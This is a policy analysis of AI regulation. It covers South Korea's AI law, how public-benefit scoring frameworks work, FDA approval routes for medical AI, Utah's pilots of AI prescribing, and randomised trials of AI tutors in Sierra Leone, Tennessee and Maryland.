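| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and mark its output as AI-generated |
| Realistic fake images, sound or video | Label them so that users can clearly recognise them as AI-generated |
| High-impact AI, used in areas such as hiring, loans, health care and energy | Tell users in advance, manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records |
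| Very large systems, trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Identify and reduce risks, monitor accidents and report to the ministry |

High-impact AI resembles the EU's high-risk category, but South Korea bans no AI practices outright. Companies that offer high-impact AI should also try to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, though they face no penalty if they don't.

The labelling duty has a large gap because it applies to businesses that provide AI but not to the people who use it, who Park points out are responsible for most deepfakes. The government confirms in The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* that even someone who builds an image generator purely as a hobby is exempt.

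The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. That is roughly a tenth of what one American lender expected to spend complying with part of Colorado's law, so a company that considered only the fine might prefer to pay it. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies can be fined for failing to give advance notice, while a missing label leads to an order to correct it. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the law, can also order a company to suspend what it is doing, which would worry a large company much more than the fine.

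For now, the ministry is mostly not enforcing the duties. It announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, which runs until at least January 2027, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The law's first year therefore offers little evidence of whether the duties work.

The support measures moved faster. In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported on revised rules that extend help paying for AI services to people the law regards as vulnerable with respect to AI, talented people at universities outside the Seoul area, and science and engineering professionals. Digital Today reported that amendments due to take effect in July would let a public venture fund support AI start-ups and would help universities and companies set up research institutes. Since the law passed, legislators have added three articles to its chapter on developing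 AI and none to its chapter on trust.

### A job applicant in Busan

The ministry also narrowed the duties before they took effect. Suppose Minji applies for a job at a shipyard in Busan that screens applicants with software bought from a reseller. Under the EU Act, the developer and the shipyard would both have duties, and the law would protect Minji.

The Korean Act mostly protects "users", whom it defines as people or organisations that receive AI products or services. According to Park, the ministry's guidelines count the shipyard as a user. The developer and the reseller therefore have to tell the shipyard that the software contains AI and have a plan to protect the shipyard. The shipyard has no duties toward Minji under this law. The guidelines recommend that developers consider people like her, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute.

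The software may not count as high-impact. The statute lists hiring as a high-impact area, but the guidelines cover only fully automated hiring. If a recruiter at the shipyard makes the final decision, the extra duties probably do not apply. The ministry has said that few current uses apart from highly automated vehicles qualify as high-impact, and that the rules are meant for future risks. South Korea's data protection law gives Minji a right to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions, but that right probably does not apply either if a recruiter decides.

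Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and Park thinks the statute's wording fits companies like the shipyard better than it fits developers and resellers. He sits on the presidential AI council and helped prepare proposals to amend the law. The council, which exists under the same Act, concluded in its action plan of February 2026 that the regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It told the ministry to work on amendments.

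Critics of South Korea's law want to change it in opposite directions. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, recommends narrowing the definition of AI so that the Act covers only systems that create new problems for regulators. Korean civic groups have pushed for EU-style bans on some practices.

### More AI, safer AI and AI for a public need

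Both laws combine three aims that call for different policy tools: more AI of any kind, safer AI, and AI that meets an identified public need, such as shorter waits for a diagnosis.

| Aim | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| More AI | Shared computers and data, research, training, encouragement to use AI | Start-up funding, clusters, data centres, priority for AI products in public purchasing |
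| Safer AI | Guidelines, advice, studies of cases in which AI harmed people's rights | Notices, labels, duties for high-impact and very large systems, a safety institute |
| AI for a named public need | AI to make public administration more efficient | Help with the cost of AI for vulnerable people |

The last row is the shortest, and its entries are modest. The Korean subsidy is for people who need help, but it doesn't specify what the AI should do for them. South Korea's parliament has approved a separate law on AI in public administration, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use*. Efficient administration is a public need, but a broad one, since an office can become more efficient by answering letters sooner or by employing fewer people to answer them.

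Unlike steering, promotion helps AI in general rather than particular products. In the example of products A, B and C, a subsidy of 5 for B alone was enough to make the firm build B once a harm limit had ruled out C. A grant of 5 for any AI product would instead raise the firm's earnings from 10 to 15 for A and from 6 to 11 for B. The firm would still build A, so taxpayers would be paying for a product it would have built without the grant.

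Promotion achieves more where companies would otherwise build no AI. If a shared supercomputer lets a small firm develop a product it otherwise could not afford to, the country gains a product without officials having to know which product would be best. This should appeal to anyone who shares Easterbrook's doubts about officials' foresight. But it is a bet that the extra products will, on the whole, do more good than harm to people who don't buy them.

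South Korea's purchasing rules both promote AI and steer public bodies toward products that have been examined more carefully. Public bodies should give priority to AI products, and a statutory industry association checks whether a product really uses AI. A scheduling tool could qualify even if it saves nobody any time. Under another article, public bodies that want high-impact AI should give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights. Neither rule favours a product for meeting a public need, such as shortening the wait for disability benefits.

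A budget would show a government's priorities better than the text of a law does, but neither law sets one. The Japanese Act requires the government to take the necessary financial measures, and the Korean one has an article on expanding funds for the AI industry. The published figures for computing power show efforts to produce more AI, but not to steer it toward particular uses. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the Korean government and industry plan to acquire more than 260,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer that opened to outside users in January 2025, has 6,128. These figures are not comparable, because the Korean one covers a national plan that includes private companies, while the Japanese one covers a single machine that predates the country's AI law. Counting the chips as steering would require knowing how much of their time the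 governments reserve for uses such as medical research.

### Scoring public benefit

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a framework for checking whether a country's AI policy aims at public benefit. It has 25 criteria in five categories. An evaluator reads the country's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, then scores each part of each criterion from 1 to 5. A 1 means a proper search found nothing, a 2 means the policy only mentions the issue, and a 5 means the policy covers it in detail. If the evaluator cannot tell whether a provision exists, they leave that part unscored.

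One criterion, societal benefit, consists of three questions. Applied to the text of Japan's Act alone, they might produce these scores:

| Question | What earns a 4 | What Japan's Act contains | Rough score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy identify where AI can benefit society? | Clearly identified key areas | Public administration, and otherwise business in general | 2 or 3 |
| Does it reward AI that addresses social needs? | Clear and meaningful incentives | Shared computers and data, for any purpose | 2 |
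| Does it measure AI's effect on society? | Clear metrics | Studies of cases in which AI harmed people's rights | 2 |

The average is between 2 and 2.3. This is an illustration, not a result from Prabhakar and colleagues, who require scoring everything a country has adopted. Japan's national plan could raise the score considerably. Still, the exercise distinguishes promoting AI from steering it quite well. A government could earn a 4 on every question by naming a goal such as earlier diagnosis of dementia in rural areas, paying clinics that achieve it and publishing the average time to diagnosis each year.

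Societal benefit makes up 4 percent of the overall score, because each category carries 20 percent and societal benefit is one of five equally weighted criteria in its category. A country that went from 1 to 5 on all three societal benefit questions would raise its overall score by only 0.16 points (0.04 × 4). For readers interested in public benefit, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total, and Prabhakar and colleagues also advise starting with the separate results.

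Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any country in full. In their worked example, which covers legal force, the EU and Korean AI laws would each get a 5 because they are binding statutes, and Singapore's voluntary framework would get a 2. South Korea would therefore get the top mark for legal force at a time when its ministry has suspended nearly all fines. They acknowledge that the score does not measure enforcement or practical influence, and that scoring based on documents can underrate voluntary guidance that companies follow and agencies that work well without detailed published rules.

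The scoring guide does not always stay within that limit. To score a 5 for incentives, a policy must "effectively promote" beneficial AI, which nobody can determine just by reading the policy. Evaluators may also disagree about whether "public administration" is specific enough for a 3, and Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet tested how often that happens.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents another tool for scoring policy texts, based on how strongly they emphasise each of five goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. This tool also does not judge whether a policy works. Because public benefit is not one of the five goals, a grant for rural clinics and a grant for any AI start-up could both count as industrial policy.

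### Learning before choosing goals

One possible defense of the Japanese and Korean laws is that it is too early to choose goals for AI. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that regulators should approach AI with humility because nobody knows its long-term effects. They give the example of early steam trains, when authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. A legislature that set detailed goals for AI today might make a similar mistake. A framework law lets officials start with institutions and guidelines, watch what happens and adjust.

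This supports a light law only if officials learn from it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject simply waiting for the facts, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They want regulators to gather evidence continually and revise both the rules and their own methods. They admit this is hard, because rules are often difficult to agree on and institutions tend to prefer stability.

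By that standard, both laws are incomplete. Japan's government must study cases of harm and review the Act, but the Act sets no date for the review, and companies have no specific duty to report incidents. South Korea's law provides for surveys, statistics and indicators, but during the grace period the ministry investigates only the worst cases. In September 2025, four months before the duties took effect, the ministry published its plan to narrow them, so it cannot have based the plan on experience of applying them. Park attributes the change to worries about overlapping rules and compliance costs, and to a worldwide shift toward lighter regulation.

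Critics of open-ended laws reply that somebody will choose the goals anyway, probably industry. Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's explanation that companies with a lot at stake have more reason to influence rules than members of the public, who each have little at stake. Suppose a rule saves each of five companies 1 billion won and costs each of 10 million people 1,000 won (less than a dollar). The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but only the companies will hire lobbyists. Companies can also influence officials without bribing them, by supplying expertise the officials lack and affecting which problems they discuss.

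Waiting can also make goals harder to change later. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who set it out in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still change its direction but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, people and businesses depend on the technology, which makes it harder to change.

South Korea's experience partly supports the critics. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the government recommendations in 2021 and in 2025, when it asked officials not to require outside certification. Park says the government considered these views carefully, partly because of its alliance and trade with the United States. An industry association also helps decide which products get priority in public purchasing.

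Besides industry, civic groups and government bodies influenced the law. The ministry had wanted to include the principle "allow first, regulate later", but legislators dropped it after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. A bill to postpone the regulatory duties for three years failed. Park puts much of the blame for the law's broad scope on the ministry. It began as a postal agency and later took charge of telecommunications and the internet, and he thinks it wanted authority over AI too.

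Naming a specific goal would let outsiders check whether the government had met it, though it would not keep lobbyists away. If Japan's plan promised faster dementia diagnosis by 2028, a newspaper could compare waiting times and report whether the government had kept its promise. A promise to be the friendliest country for AI is much harder to check.

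## Medical AI: approval that asks whether a product works

A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing dementia in the United States usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software works. None of the laws covered so far requires this. The Ghent company chooses its own accuracy target, and Elena's lender never has to show that its scores improve lending. US medical device law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population.

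Congress could set such a standard in 1976 because people mostly agree on what medicine is for. A law that covers many sectors lacks that advantage. The EU AI Act leaves requirements for clinical evidence to the EU's medical device law, and an AI tutor faces no comparable test before it goes on sale.

### Three routes to market

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, about 76 percent in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) by the vendor IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also sorted the entries by regulatory route.

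| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Probable benefits outweigh probable risks, under controls the FDA sets for that kind of device | 40 (2.5%) |
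| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 (96.2%) |

The FDA warns that its list is not comprehensive. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a separate study, which found that the same share of devices (1,376 of 1,430) had gone through the 510(k) route by the end of 2025.

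LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, shows the kind of evidence the De Novo route can require. When its maker applied, there was no similar product to compare it with. The maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those without it. The FDA had to judge whether finding disease in people who might never see an eye specialist was worth the missed cases and false alarms. It authorised the product in 2018.

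A De Novo decision also creates a new category of device. Later companies can take the 510(k) route by comparing their products to the first one, so the first company does the hardest work.

### What similarity proves

Suppose a start-up in Ohio makes software that spots likely strokes on brain scans and moves them to the top of the radiologist's queue. To get 510(k) clearance, it would:

1. Find a product already legally on sale with the same intended use.
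2. Explain how its technology differs, and show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.
3. Run the software on stored scans that experts have already labelled, and show that it performs about as well as the older product.
4. Send the results to the FDA, which decides whether the two are substantially equivalent.

Suppose the stored scans come from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had a stroke. The older product flags 44 of the strokes and the new one flags 45. This is good evidence that the two products perform similarly, but it doesn't show what would have happened without either. If radiologists working through the queue in the usual order would have found 43 of those 45 strokes in time anyway, the new software gives at most two patients a better chance. Those patients benefit only if a doctor acts on the alert. A false alarm can also push someone else's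 scan down the queue.

The older product may itself have reached the market by resembling an even older one, so a long chain of clearances can depend on a single early study. The FDA can ask for clinical data during a 510(k) review, but it often accepts tests on stored images.

A sensible argument for this is that earlier research has already shown that stroke patients do better when doctors treat them sooner, so a company need not prove it again. Trials for every new tool that sharpens X-rays would be expensive, and doctors would learn little from them. The argument is weaker when it is unclear whether a finding leads to a better outcome, as when software detects tiny abnormalities that might never have made the patient ill.

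### The evidence behind 903 devices

RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported on a study by Siontis and colleagues that looked for clinical evidence in the summaries the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. The study covered the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list through August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 had De Novo authorisation. Nearly three-quarters of the 903 were software alone.

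| What the public summaries contain | Devices |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| An explicit statement that the company did no such study | 218 (24%) |
| Neither | 180 (20%) |

Of the 505 devices with a study, only 41 had a prospective one, meaning that researchers planned it before collecting the data. Only 12, or about one in 75 of all 903 devices, had a randomised trial, which is the best way to find out whether a device itself makes a difference. Fewer than a third of the 505 had separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had results by age.

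The FDA has described its reviews more favourably, stating in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that listed devices had passed a review of their overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA sees confidential files and Siontis and colleagues read only the summaries. But a hospital deciding what to buy mostly sees the summaries too. This count would also miss any better studies that doctors and hospitals may run after a product goes on sale.

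Even so, these companies had to give a regulator a file on their product's performance before selling it. The United States does not require this of companies that make hiring software. The effectiveness standard changes what companies have to prove, but for most AI devices it has not produced proof that patients live longer or feel better.

### Apps, advice and chatbots

Congress narrowed the FDA's authority over software in 2016. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company can therefore market an app for better sleep without FDA review, but would need review if it claimed the same app treats insomnia.

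Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to check the reasons for the advice instead of relying on the advice itself. A program that lists treatment options from a published guideline could qualify. The stroke software and programs that advise patients directly could not.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance interpreting both exemptions more broadly. Some wristbands that estimate blood pressure can now count as wellness products if their makers make only wellness claims. The agency also said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives doctors a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. Previously, software could be regulated as a device because it offered one recommendation instead of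 several. The change removes an incentive to add poor options to the software's advice, but it also lets more software reach doctors without independent testing.

General chatbots are the largest gap. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from how the company describes and designs the software. Software sold for assessing moles needs authorisation and must pass an effectiveness test, but a general chatbot usually needs neither, even if thousands of people send it pictures of their moles. The general statutes on deception still apply to what the chatbot's seller promises.

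Generative AI, which produces text or images, is also hard to test when a company does sell it for medical use. It may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may have built it on another company's model, which may later change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking advice on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new duties.

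The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI medical devices would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that explains to patients what a cholesterol test measures would be low on both scales, while one that orders a blood thinner by itself would be high on both. The Chamber likes the structure but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay patients' access to useful tools.

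The paper drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as widely varied. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device makers all took part. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, also wants oversight that depends on risk. Agreeing on that principle does not settle the harder question of how much evidence each level of risk should require.

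### Who pays, and for what

Permission to sell a device does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, covers only care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness. This gives the government a second chance to judge whether a product is worth having and, unlike a safety rule, lets it fund the products that are.

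Software that benefits patients does not always save the hospital money. Medicare pays hospitals a mostly fixed sum for each stay, so a hospital saves money when software helps patients go home a day earlier, and it may buy that software without further help. But the hospital saves nothing if the software prevents a second illness two years later.

Medicare can add a temporary payment for new technology that offers a "substantial clinical improvement" over existing care. In 2020 it agreed to add up to $1,040 per patient for a stroke-detection program. This resembles the subsidy for product B, with an added test of benefit. But Medicare waives this test for devices in an FDA program for promising "breakthrough" products, so it can pay for them before there is proof that they improve care. Paying for each use also encourages frequent use of the software, even for patients who don't need it.

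Paying for results would be closer to steering. In December 2025 Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year trial that ties payment for technology-supported care of chronic conditions to results such as lower blood pressure. Germany has done something similar since 2020 with apps that doctors prescribe. Public insurers there must pay for an app on the official list, but its maker has to prove a positive effect, such as better health or easier access to care. Makers without enough evidence can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while they run a study.

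When an insurer pays for results, companies will concentrate on whatever results it measures. If it paid only for lower blood pressure, they might neglect patients whose tablets make them dizzy. Insurers should therefore choose the measure carefully, though they can revise it more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

### An acne prescription in Provo

Device law governs the product, but states decide who may practise medicine. In October 2026 Utah began letting an app from Nolla Health, a New York company, write initial prescriptions for acne. The company says Utah is the first American state to authorise such a pilot.

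Suppose Maya, who is 24 and lives in Provo, has moderate acne. She pays $4.99 a month for the app, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app chooses from a short list of approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills. If Maya were pregnant or under 18, or if her acne were severe, the app would have to block the prescription or send her case to a doctor.

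Oversight loosens in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of them.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
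| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect or case the app passed on | None given |

Accounts of the last stage differ. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) both describe weekly samples. The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, matches the company's account of a monthly 10 percent sample and is probably more reliable.

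The legal basis is a contract. Utah's AI office can suspend or adjust a state rule for one company for up to a year, with two possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. It bars Nolla from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. After a serious injury, Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

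Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, who remains responsible for it. In the final stage, however, the doctor may never see as many as nine in ten of them. Maya could still sue if a cream injured her, and the company must insure itself against such claims or set money aside for them.

The state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it before the pilot began. Her question is reasonable because Congress's exemption for decision-support software does not cover software that analyses images or serves patients directly, and the app does both. Utah's office replies only that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

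### What 95 percent agreement means

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier cases.

This measures whether the app prescribes what doctors would from the same photographs and answers. It is a useful check on a new prescriber, but it cannot show whether Maya's skin improves. Acne creams often take about 12 weeks to work, and the app could finish the first stage after four, before anyone knows how its first patients did.

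One hundred cases is also a small sample. If doctors would agree with the app only 93 percent of the time overall, it would still have about a 29 percent chance of scoring 95 percent or better on 100 cases. With 400 cases, the chance would fall below 10 percent. Utah's office refers to agreement across "hundreds of cases", which would be a more reliable test if the state counts that many before letting the company advance.

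The safety target has the same problem. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170. Seeing no reactions is reassuring mainly because doctors already know that acne creams rarely cause serious harm.

Nolla does collect some evidence on results. Patients answer weekly questions about their progress, and Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company's monthly reports include the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed". But acne can improve by itself, and the published terms include no comparison group. If 70 percent of the app's patients had clearer skin after three months, nobody could tell how many would have improved with an over-the-counter cream.

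Access to care is the main public benefit that Boyd and the company hope for. Boyd points to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. To measure access, the state would need to know how many patients would otherwise have gone untreated and how many switched from a dermatologist. It could ask patients when they sign up. It could also run a small trial that randomly assigns volunteers to the app or an online doctor, then compare their skin and costs after 12 weeks.

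### The refill pilots

Utah began with an easier task, renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Doctronic's software does this for 192 drugs used in conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, considers its safeguards meaningful, including doctors' review of the first 250 patients. The state later tightened the review requirement to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list. Reviewing each group separately makes sense because a good record with cholesterol tablets is little evidence that the software will do well with antidepressants.

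This time the state chose broader criteria. It said it would judge the pilot on how promptly patients got refills, whether they kept taking their medicine, and on access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Several of these come close to measuring public benefit.

The early results that have attracted attention also measure agreement. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic in 91 percent of cases at first and 97 percent after a second review. Nolla's 95 percent threshold falls between these figures, so a company could pass or fail depending on which review counts. Yesil, a doctor, adds that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and does not prove that automated refills prevent harm from drugs.

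### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. People who distrust licensing will see this as doctors defending their income. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, Castro argues that health boards dominated by physicians may have little incentive to approve AI services that compete with physicians. He wants officials to examine whether each licensing rule protects consumers or only existing licence holders.

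The conflict of interest is real, but it does not show that the board was wrong. Doctors also know more than most people about what can go wrong with a refill. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to "giving something that is not human a medical license" in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. A patient with no financial stake could share that worry.

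Delay can also injure people, which regulators may overlook because nobody sues over a product that never reached the market. Suppose ten medical tools are ready for sale. Eight would each prevent 100 serious injuries a year, and two would each cause 600. Selling all ten immediately would prevent 800 injuries and cause 1,200 in the first year, so it would be worth waiting a year for testing that reliably caught the two bad tools. If the bad tools caused only 300 injuries each, waiting would lead to 200 more injuries that year than selling all ten, though keeping the bad tools off the market could still make up for that in later years.

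Review should therefore be lighter where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. Utah follows this principle by starting with acne creams and excluding controlled drugs. The FDA does too, by requiring less evidence for low-risk products than for implants.

Whether approval protects incumbents depends on the route. In the 2026 fiscal year the FDA charged about $26,000 to review a standard 510(k) application and about $580,000 for full approval, before any discount for small companies. Clinical trials can cost far more than these fees. A start-up with a new and risky product faces a serious barrier, but one whose product resembles an existing one can use the 510(k) route fairly cheaply. That route weakens the evidence of benefit but makes it easier for newcomers to compete. Requiring outcome trials from every company would fix the weak evidence but make it harder for newcomers to compete, unless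 a public insurer or research agency helped pay for the trials.

Castro wants the government to promote AI through a national strategy with adoption targets in ten sectors, and he points out that moving American health care toward electronic records took roughly $40 billion of federal spending. But under a target for the number of clinics using AI, a clinic using the stroke software would count the same whether the software helped two patients in 1,000 or none.

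Utah has partly addressed the conflict of interest. Its medical board advises on proposals and can object publicly, but the AI office and the state's licensing division make the decision. The pilots continued after the board called for their suspension, and the AI office says it met with the board to discuss its concerns.

The contracts could give a lasting advantage to the companies that sign them first. Each contract relaxes the rules for one named company, so a rival to Nolla must negotiate its own contract while Nolla gathers patients and data. The office says its main purpose is to learn whether the underlying rules should change. Changing them would open the market to everyone, but legislators would need to know whether the app benefited patients, which its rate of agreement with doctors does not measure.

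## AI tutors: lawful products with uncertain benefit

A company can sell an AI tutor to an American school without testing whether students learn from it. Utah at least required the company Nolla to show that its acne app prescribes in much the same way as doctors.

Suppose a company in Boise sells an AI maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The tutor stores their chats securely, shares nothing with advertisers, treats every pupil alike and gives the full answer whenever a pupil asks. It breaks no rule, and pupils finish their exercises quickly, but it may leave them worse at maths. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams they took without it. Students given a version that guided them like a tutor did not do worse on the exams.

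### What the law demands of a tutor

Two American privacy laws and the EU AI Act cover much of what the Boise company does.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (US, 1974) | The school must control how the company uses pupils' records, and the company can use them only for the school's purposes. Parents can see the records and ask for corrections. |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US, 1998) | For children under 13, the company must explain what data it collects, get a parent's consent, protect the data and delete it when it is no longer needed. Schools can usually consent for parents if the data serve only education. Since April 2026, passing data to others to train AI needs separate consent. |
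| EU AI Act, education list | From December 2027, a tutor that evaluates what pupils have learned, including to decide what they study next, counts as high-risk. The company then has the same duties as one that sells hiring software, including looking for bias and declaring the tutor's accuracy. |

None of these laws requires the company to find out whether pupils learn more with the tutor than without it, or whether the tutor takes time away from something better, such as a teacher's explanation. Discrimination law does not solve this problem, because a tutor that is equally ineffective for every group creates no disparity.

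The EU's accuracy duty comes closest to requiring evidence that an AI tutor helps pupils. If the tutor decides that a pupil has mastered fractions, the company must declare how often it gets such judgements right. But a tutor could judge every pupil correctly without helping any of them learn. The other education uses on the EU's list of high-risk systems are admissions, placement and detecting cheating in exams, so the list mainly addresses unfair decisions about pupils. It may not cover a chatbot that explains homework but evaluates nobody.

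General statutes on deception cover a product's effectiveness only when the company makes a claim about it. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle federal charges that it had claimed without good evidence that the games helped people at work and school. A regulator has little to test if the Boise company promises only "personalised support".

### Three trials of AI tutors

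Researchers usually report the effects of teaching in standard deviations (SD), because tests use different scales. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, about two-thirds of pupils usually score between 400 and 600. A gain of 0.26 SD on that test is 26 points, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

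Three randomised trials from 2026 give very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial in June, and *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) gives the details. Oreopoulos and Low reported their Tennessee trial in August. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reported the University of Maryland's trial in October.

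| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | About 2,500 in 18 middle schools, in remedial maths | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning feature | Khanmigo, alongside Khan Academy's online exercises | The university's own chatbot, built on GPT-4o |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the chatbot |
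| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Outcome measured | A maths test written for the trial | The district's regular maths test | Final course grades |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year (+0.08 in the second year) | -0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
| A middle student would move to | 60th percentile | 52nd or 53rd percentile | 36th percentile |
| Money and backing | Google.org and the Gates Foundation | The Smith Richardson Foundation, the research centre J-PAL and two Canadian research councils | The university built the tool, and its provost asked for the study |

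### Why the results differ

Teachers in Sierra Leone ran every session. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. They were meant to do this in two of the four weekly maths lessons, for a total of 12 hours. In the Gemini classes, 69 percent of pupils reached 12 hours.

In Tennessee, pupils practised on Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions, but using Khanmigo, its AI tutor, was optional. Almost all of them tried it, but in the second year, of the sessions where a typical pupil got something wrong, only 17 percent included a message to the tutor. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk". Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat.

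Students in Maryland used their tutor even less. Only about 15 percent of those with access chose to use it, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in tutor mode, which guides students toward an answer. Most left it in the default mode, which gives the answer immediately, as the Boise company's product does.

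The results also depend on what the comparison groups did. Pupils in Sierra Leone who did not get Gemini had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may come from working in pairs on a device or from the extra lesson planning. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of the comparison sessions, which made it harder for Khanmigo to outperform them.

Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils' gains with Khanmigo resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI. This non-randomised comparison relies on separate estimates from classrooms that happened to practise more or less, so Khanmigo may still have contributed something. A companion experiment in the same county isolates the AI's effect better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils either AI help or ordinary software help with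 maths exercises. The pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from pupils who had AI and had to master one skill before moving to the next, but those gains were only marginally significant.

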